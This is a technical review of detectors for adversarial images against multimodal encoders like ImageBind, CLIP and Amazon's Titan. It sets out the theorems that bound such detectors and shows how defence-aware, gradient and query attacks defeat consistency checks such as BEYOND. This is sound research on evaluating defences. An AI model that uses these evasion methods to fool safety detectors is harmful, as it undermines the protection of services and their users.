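Suppose a detector is robust at 8/255 on some photograph, so it gets the clean version right and never gives a wrong label within that distance. The new classifier works in two steps:

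1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search everything within 4/255 of the image for a version that the detector accepts, and use the label of that version.

Suppose an attacker has changed the photograph by up to 4/255. The search is certain to find an image that the detector accepts, because the clean photograph is in range and is one such image. The search may find a different one first, but that image is within 4/255 of the attacked photograph, which is within 4/255 of the clean one, so it is at most 8/255 from the clean photograph. The detector's guarantee covers that distance, so any image it accepts there has the right label.

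Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is impractical because it has to search too many images. Each colour value can take nine settings within 4/255 of its current one, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷² candidates. Gradient methods can search faster, but they aren't guaranteed to find an accepted image.

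If a detector implies a classifier far more robust than any yet built, the detector is either a breakthrough or weaker than its designers believe, even if the classifier is unusable. Tramèr points out that nobody knows how to make classifiers much more robust simply by spending more computing time on each image, and the evidence suggests that the main limit is a lack of training data.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best one available in 2021. One of the 12 was feature squeezing, whose ImageNet results implied at least 67% accuracy under attack at a distance where the best classifier reached 54%. Such figures arose mainly because most designers had tested their detectors on a few fixed attacks and treated the result as if it covered every attack.

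The same arithmetic applies to the consistency check on ImageBind. Tramèr adds the false alarms, missed attacks and errors on clean images to get an upper limit on the total error. Suppose the encoder labels 75% of clean photographs correctly. With the estimated 5% false alarms and 0.2% missed attacks at 16/255, the detector would be robust on at least 69.8% of photographs. This would imply a classifier with 69.8% accuracy at 8/255. The ImageNet classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had 30% accuracy at 5/255, and a larger budget would reduce that further. The estimated detection rate of 99.8% is therefore very unlikely to hold for all attackers, even without the evidence from attacks that closed most of the gap.

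A detector can also pass this test and still fail. The noise-based detector of Roth and colleagues implied 66% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a distance where the best classifier reached 79%, so its claimed performance looked unremarkable. Later attacks reduced its detection rate to 0%.

The theorem doesn't rule out robust detection. People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classification must be possible. The proof also relies on a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that two steps never take you farther than the sum of their lengths. The usual measure of a patch's size lacks this property, so the proof doesn't cover attacks that put a visible patch on an image.

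### A consistency check that does work

Tramèr also proved the reverse by constructing a detector that is itself a consistency check. The detector uses a classifier that is robust at 4/255 and rejects an input if the classifier gives any image within 4/255 of it a different label. This detector is robust at 8/255.

Suppose the detector accepts an attacked image. The image halfway between the attacked image and the clean photograph it came from is within 4/255 of both. The classifier labels this halfway image correctly because it is close enough to the clean photograph. The check found no disagreement around the attacked image, so the classifier must give the attacked image the same correct label.

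The proof relies on the detector trying every possible small change and on its encoder already being robust. The augmentation detector tries only six changes, and its encoder isn't robust.

Certified classifiers can approximate the exhaustive check by proving, for some images, that no change within a given distance alters the label. Tramèr's comparison includes a certified CIFAR-10 classifier with 39% accuracy at 4/255. The theorem implies that a detector with 39% accuracy at 8/255 can be built from it, close to the 37% reached by the best certified detector available at the time. However, a detector built this way may be no more accurate on clean images than the classifier is under attack.

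### The cost of making the encoder more stable

A defender whose detector raises too many false alarms might train the encoder to be more stable under the detector's augmentations. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues studied a related problem in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, which looks at classifiers that apply a random change to every image before labelling it. If the classifier gives the same answer with and without the change for every input, the change has no effect on its answers, including its answers to adversarial images.

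They prove the trade-off in a small model. Each input is a single number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The classifier looks only at the sign. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1, which pushes many inputs over the boundary. The defender then repairs the damage, first by moving the boundary and then by taking a majority vote over many noisy copies. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can move the input by 0.5, their formulas give:

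| Classifier | Correct, clean | Correct answers that survive the attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% | 69% |
| Random noise | 71% | 86% | 61% |
| Noise, boundary moved | 76% | 84% | 64% |
| Noise, boundary moved, majority vote | 84% | 82% | 69% |

The third column gives robustness as Gao and colleagues measure it. This measure rises when the noise makes the classifier less reliable and falls again as the defender restores that reliability. In the last column, the defence never increases the number of inputs the classifier gets right under attack, at least with these settings.

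The theorem covers only this one-dimensional setting, so Gao and colleagues also ran experiments on photographs. They tested BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in a row, with up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at an attack budget of 8/255. Training the classifier on transformed images raised its accuracy on clean images above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Random noise showed the same pattern. Targeted attacks were almost impossible against strong noise until the classifier had been trained to handle it.

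Their other main finding is that many random defences have too little randomness to stop ordinary attacks. They repeated earlier attacks on five defences, using more or smaller steps instead of averaging over random draws at each step, and the success rates were between 96.1% and 100%. Over many steps, ordinary PGD uses enough different draws to average out the randomness without a separate averaging procedure.

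A consistency check can partly escape this trade-off, because it needs the encoder to be stable only on clean images. Gao and colleagues similarly suggest that future defences should confine the variation to adversarial inputs. Encouragingly, Bahat and colleagues found that training on mirrored clean images didn't weaken their mirror-based detector. But stability on adversarial images would remove the signal, as Malik and colleagues saw in versions of CLIP trained on such images. The safety of the check therefore depends on instability that nobody designed into the encoder and that an attacker can try to eliminate for each image.

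### When the meaning changes and the embedding doesn't

A stable answer can also be wrong because the image has changed and the answer hasn't. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two ways for a classifier to fail on an altered image x′ within distance ε of the original:

- Too much sensitivity means that the classifier's label changes although a person sees the same thing. These are the usual adversarial inputs.
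- Too much invariance means that a person sees something else but the classifier's label stays the same.

In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and overly invariant classifiers still answer 3.

Preventing one of the two failures exposes a classifier to the other whenever the distance measure doesn't match people's judgment of which images are similar. Suppose the closest image that a person would label differently is at distance 5, while an image at distance 8 still looks the same as the original. A classifier that is robust only up to distance 5 may get the image at distance 8 wrong. Extending its robustness to distance 8 would force it to give the image at distance 5 the original's label, which is wrong.

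A better distance measure would remove the conflict, but finding one is as hard as the original task. If a measure always put images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, a program could label any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

In their main experiment, the researchers altered handwritten digits from MNIST by up to 40% of the full brightness range (102/255) and asked 40 people to label them. An automated method changed the label people gave for 37 of 100 digits. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand, the label changed for 88% of them. They then tested a classifier with a mathematical proof that it keeps the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of this size. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would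 keep the original label even when the edit changed which digit people saw.

All the classifiers trained to resist attacks did worse on these inputs than an undefended one. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved their agreement with people, but they still agreed less than the undefended classifier did.

A bad input can also pass a consistency check if the encoder is insensitive to the edit that changed its meaning, such as one that turned a 3 into a 5. The encoder will probably be insensitive to that edit in the augmented copies too, so the score stays high. The check also depends on someone choosing augmentations that preserve meaning, which no simple distance measure can judge. For example, turning an image upside down changes a 6 into a 9.

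These results transfer only loosely to detectors on large encoders. A change of 102/255 is more than six times the usual budget of 16/255. But Tramèr and colleagues also cite a case in which a pattern of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, so the problem isn't confined to large changes. More importantly, they studied final labels and state that their argument doesn't cover a network's internal features, which include embeddings. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless expect the same trade-off in encoders. They argue that even an encoder with certified robustness might not stop their attacks, because it could be too sensitive or too invariant.

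### Detecting an attack and answering correctly anyway

The theorems so far compare detection with robust classification. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study detection in a setting that limits computing power and training data instead of the size of the perturbation, so the attacker may send any input.

An earlier version of the paper compares two defences. In both, the defender trains a model, shows it to the attacker but keeps some information private, and then receives a batch of inputs. In defence by detection, the defender can only raise an alarm, while in defence by mitigation the defender can also replace the model's answers with new ones computed after the inputs arrive.

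For classification, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector already counts as a mitigator that keeps the model's answers. A mitigator can be turned into a detector by counting how often its answers differ from the model's. Suppose the target error is 1% and a batch holds 1,000 inputs. On a clean batch, the model and the mitigator are each wrong at most 20 times, so their answers differ at most 40 times. If an attack makes the model wrong more than 70 times while the mitigator is wrong at most 30 times, their answers differ more than 40 times, and the detector raises the alarm.

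This consistency check also gets its guarantee from something augmentations don't provide, a second output from a mitigator that already withstands the attacker. The augmentation detector compares outputs from a single encoder, and the attacker can compute gradients through every augmented copy.

The comparison is unreliable for generative tasks, where a question can have many good answers. Two correct captions of one photograph may have few words in common, so a disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong. Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which mitigation is possible but detection isn't. Its questions come in levels of difficulty, and a model trained on K examples can answer up to about level K. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions, each harder than the last, until the model fails. The attacker then sends the hardest question in encrypted form, so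 it looks like any other question. A detector can't recognise it, but a mitigator can answer it after collecting roughly √K more examples, or about 100 if K is 10,000.

The construction depends on several cryptographic assumptions, including the existence of encryption that allows computing on encrypted data. Its purpose is to prove that the two defences can differ, and nothing suggests that captioning or image generation works the same way. Still, it gives a formal reason to think that computing done after an input arrives can add protection that a fixed model can't provide.

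Another of their theorems shows that every learnable classification task has either an attack that fools all sufficiently weaker defenders or a defence that withstands all sufficiently weaker attackers. "Sufficiently weaker" means, roughly, having less than the square root of the other side's computing resources, such as a thousand units against a million. The theorem doesn't establish which of the two exists for photographs. Gluch et al., in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, had earlier proved a version with a third possibility, a watermark. They also showed that defences against all attackers exist for tasks of bounded VC dimension, where the patterns to be learned can only be so complicated. So some tasks have safe detectors, but a high consistency score alone doesn't make a detector safe.

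### What the attack costs

Even when an attack is possible, it may require too large a perturbation to be practical. Neither the stable-but-wrong argument nor any of the theorems establishes how much larger the perturbation must be to evade the six-augmentation check. In the two-pixel example, the increase was 12% for one encoder and 124% for another, and more than doubling a perturbation may make it visible.

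The reply is strongest when attackers have little access. Gao and colleagues agree that random preprocessing makes attacks harder for people who know little about it and can make only a few queries, because it adds noise to their search. A detector could also expose the search, even if it misses the finished image. The query-based attack on ImageBind took about 19,000 queries per image. If half of them set off the alarm, the operator would see 9,500 alarms from one source, compared with about 950 from the same number of ordinary photographs at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

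Attackers can avoid this by searching on their own computers. Gao and colleagues note that someone with only query access may still work out which preprocessing a service uses and imitate it locally, unless the service keeps changing it. If the encoder is public, the attacker doesn't need to query the service until the image is ready. The attacker also needs to find the image only once, because anyone with a copy can upload it to every service that uses the same encoder and check.

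## Attempts to keep the gap open

An attacker who knows the augmentations can optimise an input against them before uploading it. The defender can try to counter this by drawing new augmentations at random for every upload.

### Random and secret augmentations

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested this idea on classifiers in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022). They began with BaRT, the defence that applies several random transformations in a row. BaRT's designers had attacked it by training small neural networks to imitate the transformations and computing gradients through the imitations. Those networks could move information by at most 10 pixels, so they couldn't imitate a crop, which often shifts parts of a photograph much further.

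Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt BaRT for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and compared ways of estimating the gradient at a budget of 16/255:

| Gradient the attacker uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% |
| Mostly imitation networks | 52.3% |
| Pretending that every transformation does nothing | 36.5% |
| Exact gradients where they exist, imitations elsewhere | 25.2% |

BaRT's settings might have been poor, so researchers also built a stronger version. An automatic search tuned how often and how strongly to apply transformations from a pool of 33, and the classifier averaged its predictions over several transformed copies of each image. It labelled 89.0% of clean images correctly. An attack using expectation over transformation only reduced accuracy to 70.8%, but an improved attack reduced it to 6.3%.

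The weaker attack was less effective because random transformations make the gradient noisy. Suppose that raising one colour value helps the attacker under 60% of the random draws and hurts under the other 40%. An attack that averages ten draws per step moves that value the right way about 73% of the time. If it pools the 100 draws from ten steps, it gets the direction right about 98% of the time. The improved attack similarly combined information across steps by using momentum, a running average of past gradients. It also used a loss function with less noisy gradients. Momentum alone left the classifier with 23% accuracy, and the new loss alone left it with 51%.

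AutoAttack did worse than either, leaving 85.5%. It usually stops attacking an image once the classifier gets it wrong, but with a random defence the next draw may give the right answer again.

Randomness helped more on CIFAR-10, where the tuned defence kept 29.9% accuracy against perturbations of 8/255. But a classifier trained on adversarial images, with no random transformations, kept 45.3%.

The attacker in these tests knew the list of transformations and how often the defence used each, but not which ones it would draw. Sitawarin and colleagues made each adversarial image once and then scored it on ten fresh sets of draws, so the 6.3% already includes any benefit from keeping the draw secret. Secrecy helps only if the attack has to match the draw, and here the same image usually worked whichever transformations were drawn.

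Random draws can even help an attacker who keeps trying. If an attacked image has a 20% chance of passing a random check on each upload, it has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten uploads. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that defences against white-box attackers should avoid randomness where possible, partly because fixed defences are easier to test. A service could derive the draw from the image's pixels so that the same file always gets the same result, but the attacker could then get a new draw by changing one pixel.

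Keeping the method secret means hiding which kinds of augmentation the detector uses. This can help if the attacker guesses badly, but the guess may not need to be exact. Zhang and colleagues' JPEG-resistant images closed about the same share of the gap under all six augmentations, although the images' low target alignment may partly explain this. A leaked method is also harder to replace than a leaked random seed, because only a limited number of augmentations preserve a photograph's meaning.

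A randomised consistency check has another drawback. A clean photograph's score varies from draw to draw, which spreads out the clean scores, so the defender has to lower the threshold to keep the same false-alarm rate.

### Fifty copies and two signals

BEYOND, the detector that He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, propose, keeps its augmentations fixed. It relies on their number and on a second signal. The program protects an ordinary image classifier with the help of a separate encoder, usually SimSiam, which its developers trained to give altered copies of a picture similar embeddings:

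1. Make 50 altered copies of the image by combining flips, crops, colour jitter and conversion to greyscale, with the same random seed every time.
2. Embed the original and the copies with the separate encoder, and use a small classifier on top of that encoder to label the copies.
3. Count the copies whose label matches the one that the protected classifier gave the original.
4. Count the copies whose embedding is close enough to the original's.
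5. Flag the image if either count is too low.

With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, BEYOND caught 82.8% of standard PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and 89.8% on ImageNet, at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Zhiyuan He and colleagues argue that if an attacker optimises against both counts at once, the gradients partly cancel. Augmentations weaken a perturbation, so the attacker needs a large one to change the copies' labels. But a large perturbation also moves the embedding, which should make the original and its copies less similar.

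The mathematical version of this argument has a gap. Let R be the encoder, δ the perturbation and W the augmentation, written as a matrix. The derivation looks at how far the perturbation moves an altered copy:

R(W(x + δ)) − R(x) ≈ ∇R(x) · Wδ

It concludes that the attacker has to keep δ small. However, the detector compares the altered copy with the attacked image, which has moved too. To the same approximation, the perturbation's effect on that difference is

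∇R(x) · (Wδ − δ)

This is zero whenever the perturbation, however large, has the same effect on the embedding before and after the augmentation. In the two-pixel example, the change (0.25, 0.25) raised both outputs by 1 and left no difference between them. Such a perturbation can change the labels of the copies while keeping their embeddings close to the original's.

So an attacker can avoid the conflict, though it can still use up part of the perturbation budget. Zhiyuan He and colleagues found that an attack at 16/255 could break either signal alone but did worse against both together. They also found that the gradients conflict less as the perturbation grows, and that their defence-aware attack breaks BEYOND completely at budgets above 16/255.

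They also attacked BEYOND with the two methods of Bryniarski and colleagues, which avoid wasting the budget on a goal that the attack has already met. The table shows the share of attacked CIFAR-10 images on which the classifier and detector together still succeeded:

| Attack | 2.6/255, 5% false alarms | 8/255, 5% false alarms | 8/255, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal steps | 88.4% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
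| Selective steps | 79.6% | 8.0% | 40.4% |

The result at the smaller budget is impressive, because the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues had already broken kept at most 17%. At 8/255, BEYOND does better than those four, which kept almost nothing, but it is still a weak defence because it fails on 92% of attacked images.

A third attack added the losses, weighting the similarity of the embeddings by α. BEYOND's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.82 at α = 0, 0.64 at α = 1, 0.65 at α = 10 and 0.93 at α = 100. Testing only α = 100 would have made the detector seem nearly unaffected.

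Adding copies improves detection only up to a point, and beyond that it may help the attacker. Detection of standard attacks improved up to about 50 copies and then levelled off, while defence-aware attacks at 8/255 were less effective against fewer copies. Zhiyuan He and colleagues suggest that a few copies differ more from one another, so they are harder for the attacker to satisfy all at once. When 50 copies come from only four kinds of change, many are near-duplicates that give the attacker more information about the same change.

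Their ranking of augmentations also differs from the one for ImageBind. Colour jitter, resizing and rotation together had an average AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.93 for greyscale, crops and two kinds of flip. SimSiam's training included colour jitter and CLIP's did not, so a defender may have to choose augmentations separately for each encoder.

No independent group seems to have published an attack on BEYOND. That is little evidence of its strength, because its designers' own attack already succeeds at 8/255.

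### Regenerating the image

A generative model can produce a cleaned-up version of an image that may differ from the original less than a blurred or compressed copy does. Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) used such models in *Breaking the Illusion* to repair attacked inputs to ImageBind. Their main tool is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Adding random noise to the code gives a slightly different image each time. They generated ten versions of each input, ran the application on all ten and took the most common answer.

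The test used the attacked images that Zhang and colleagues had released, with an image generator as the application. Without a defence, a classifier recognised the attacker's target in 62% of the generated pictures and the original object in none. With the VAE and the vote, it recognised the target in none and the original object in 43%, close to the 42% for clean images without the defence.

This is a repair and raises no alarm, but the same VAE could serve as an augmentation in a consistency check. The supplement to *Breaking the Illusion* reports the similarities that such a check would use:

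| Change to the image | Similarity, clean | Similarity, adversarial | Gap | Original object recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, ten samples | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 43% |
| Diffusion model, ten samples | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 34% |
| JPEG compression | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 25% |
| Small rotation or shift | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 32% |
| Blur | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.64 | 26% |
| Mirror image | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 17% |
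| Change of perspective | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 25% |
| Colour jitter | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 12% |

The VAE has the widest gap, mainly because it disturbs clean images so little, but the improvement hardly matters for detecting this attack. Separation is almost perfect once d, the gap divided by the typical spread of the scores, exceeds 5. The VAE has d ≈ 20, and even the mirror image, which has the lowest value, has d ≈ 9.

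The last column overstates the advantage of regeneration. With a single sample, the VAE recovered the original object only 22% of the time, slightly worse than JPEG compression and clearly worse than a small rotation. Each augmentation seems to have been tried only once, so most of the VAE's advantage may come from voting over ten samples. A vote over ten different rotations might have helped too.

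How much the added time matters depends on the application. Akbarian and colleagues put the overhead at 0.3 seconds or less per image, under 2% of the 18 seconds their full pipeline takes. For a photo search service that only embeds images, 0.3 seconds would be a much larger share of the processing time.

The paper also tests an attack that optimises through the VAE. Without the VAE, attacks began to fool the image generator at an average target alignment of 0.52. With the VAE included, most attacks were still below 0.19 after 3,000 steps. This is better evidence than a test against an attacker unaware of the defence, but it falls well short of showing that the defence is safe. The paper attributes the attack's failure partly to the VAE disrupting the flow of gradients, and defences that only disrupt gradients have a poor record. It doesn't report whether the attack succeeds with an unlimited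 budget, or what happens when the attacker computes gradients as if the VAE left its input unchanged. It also doesn't report results for JPEG-resistant images, which would be an easy test. The attack covered only the VAE, and elsewhere the paper says the attacker in its evaluation cannot optimise through the generative model at all.

*DEFUSE* (2026) provides some evidence that such gradients can be useful. It describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden flaws that make an encoder misread any image carrying a secret mark. The detector rebuilds the image from its embedding and checks whether the result resembles the original. An attack of just 20 steps at 16/255, using gradients computed through the whole rebuilding process, increased that resemblance and reduced the AUC to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images brought the AUC back to 0.90, but the attack didn't take the noise into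 account.

### Encoders trained to resist attacks

A more direct approach is to make the encoder hard to mislead. FARE, for example, trains CLIP's image encoder on attacked photographs so that their embeddings stay close to those the original CLIP gives the clean versions. If this works, the training itself closes the consistency gap by making adversarial images as stable as clean ones.

A simple bound shows why. Suppose no change within the budget can turn an embedding by more than an angle γ, and a clean photograph and its altered copy are β apart. Flips, crops and simple blurs replace each pixel with an average of old ones, so they never enlarge the attacker's biggest change. The attack can therefore turn the embeddings of the original and the copy by at most γ each, and they end up no more than

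β + 2γ

apart. On ImageBind, β is about 28 degrees on average. If γ were 5 degrees, the angle would be at most 38 degrees, which corresponds to a similarity of 0.79. That is above the estimated threshold of 0.768, so the detector would pass a typical attacked photograph.

An attack that turns the embedding by only 5 degrees would usually achieve little. A photograph's similarity to its own label is about 0.29, and to a random label about 0.09. The turn could at worst change these to about 0.21 and 0.18, so the correct label would still score higher. But a closely related label that starts at 0.25, such as a similar breed of dog, could easily overtake it, and a robust encoder with a consistency check would miss this kind of attack. Zhang and colleagues raise a related concern about robust training, because some tasks depend on distinguishing embeddings that are very close together.

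Real robust encoders have no guarantee that γ is this small. The most directly relevant measurement is from Malik and colleagues, who found that clean and adversarial images drifted by nearly the same amount under noise in FARE and DeltaCLIP-L. They measured noise drift instead of consistency under the six augmentations, but the bound suggests that the result should be similar as long as attacks move the embedding only slightly.

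At larger budgets, attacks still succeed against robust models. On Imagenette at 16/255, Sitawarin and colleagues found that training on adversarial images raised a classifier's accuracy under attack from 0% to 37.1% but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 95.4% to 78.3%. An attack that fools such a model probably needs coarser patterns that resemble the target, which are likely to survive augmentation.

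A defender can partly avoid this problem by using a robust model to classify inputs and a fragile encoder to detect attacks. Fooling the robust model takes a strong perturbation, which may then disturb the encoder. Zhiyuan He and colleagues combined BEYOND with four classifiers trained on adversarial images. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the classifiers alone had between 62.2% and 66.2% accuracy. Adding BEYOND raised this to between 81.3% and 84.4%, counting rejected attacks as successes for the defense.

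They report even better results against attackers who know about BEYOND, with 94.5% under orthogonal steps and 91.5% under selective steps at 8/255. But an attacker who knows about the detector can always ignore it and run AutoAttack, so this knowledge should never make the best attack weaker. The higher figures most likely mean that the defence-aware attacks were bad at fooling robust classifiers. Unless the two tests used different settings, the true figure is no higher than about 84%, and an attack that was good at both fooling the classifier and evading the detector could push it lower. Even so, this combination looks like the most promising of the proposals.

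### Detectors that use text prompts

Some newer detectors compare an image with many pieces of text. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) introduces A4D, which uses CLIP's similarities between an image and a set of phrases to detect attacks on other classifiers. It needs neither access to the classifier nor examples of attacks. The abstract reports state-of-the-art detection across several attacks, datasets and classifiers, but mentions no test in which the attacker also optimises against CLIP. Such an attacker would have a good starting point, because CLIP's parameters are public and a perturbation budget of 1/255 is enough to mislead it.

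Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, did report results against attackers who knew about their detector. The detector compares an image with 70 general phrases in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers and passes them to a small trained network. One of the 43 is the consistency score, calculated from three slightly altered copies of the image.

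In a test on CIFAR-10, adding the consistency features improved detection more than adding any other group of features. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the category features alone caught 74.1% of standard PGD attacks. Adding the consistency score and one related measure of stability raised this to 88.3%, and all 43 features together caught 92.9%.

Under attacks that took the detector into account, performance fell sharply. The table averages the AUC over PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack and an attack that warps the image:

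| Images | Unaware attackers | Aware attackers | Best rival, aware attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.793 | 0.693 |
| STL-10 | 0.986 | 0.838 | 0.752 |

The four rival detectors measure where an embedding lies relative to clean ones. Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that their detector remains substantially effective. But if the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, these AUCs mean it would catch only about 31% and 40% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper doesn't give the loss function of the detector-aware attacks or explain how they balance their two goals, so a better attack may well reduce these figures further.

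### Attackers without gradients

When a service keeps its encoder private, attackers can't compute gradients through it, but they can craft images against a public encoder and try them on the service, or search by querying the service. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that searching without gradients is often enough to break a defence, although attacks with gradients usually do better.

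Zhang and colleagues reached their 42% success rate against Amazon's Titan by combining the two methods, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and an average of about 18,000 queries per image. Used alone, images prepared on public encoders fooled Titan only 3% of the time, and searching with queries succeeded on 30% of examples. The test used only 50 images, so the difference between 30% and 42% could be due to chance. The 3% transfer rate suggests that keeping the encoder private gives more protection than keeping the augmentations private would, at least until the attacker starts sending queries.

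The attack on Titan didn't have to pass a consistency check. A check would probably have caught some of the images, because consistency checks work on standard query-based attacks. BEYOND's AUC against the Square attack, the search method that Zhang and colleagues adapted for Titan, was 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on ImageNet. But the images that fooled Titan had an average target alignment of only 0.42, slightly below the 0.47 between ordinary photographs and their labels. The JPEG-resistant images for ImageBind had similarly low alignment and a consistency score of 0.78, so weakly aligned images may be harder to detect.

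If a service returns embeddings for every image, an attacker can calculate the consistency score by submitting six altered copies with each candidate, which takes seven queries instead of one. At the price Zhang and colleagues paid, the cost of attacking 100 images would rise from about $108 to $757 if the search took no more steps than before. It would probably take more, because each candidate has to meet two conditions. But an attacker could save queries by scoring only the most promising candidates.

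A service can make the search harder by returning nothing for flagged images, so the attacker learns that a candidate failed but not how close it came to passing. The attacker can respond by including the consistency check in an optimisation on public encoders and submitting only the finished images. The success rate against Titan would then depend on whether stability under augmentation transfers between encoders. The 3% transfer rate doesn't measure this, because Zhang and colleagues didn't optimise those images for stability.

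Limited expertise also hinders attackers less than it used to. Carlini and colleagues asked language models to read papers on defences and write working attacks on the published code. In March 2025, the best model succeeded on 21% of the real defences. Language models have since become much better at long programming and security tasks, so an attacker may no longer need to know how to write a defence-aware attack.
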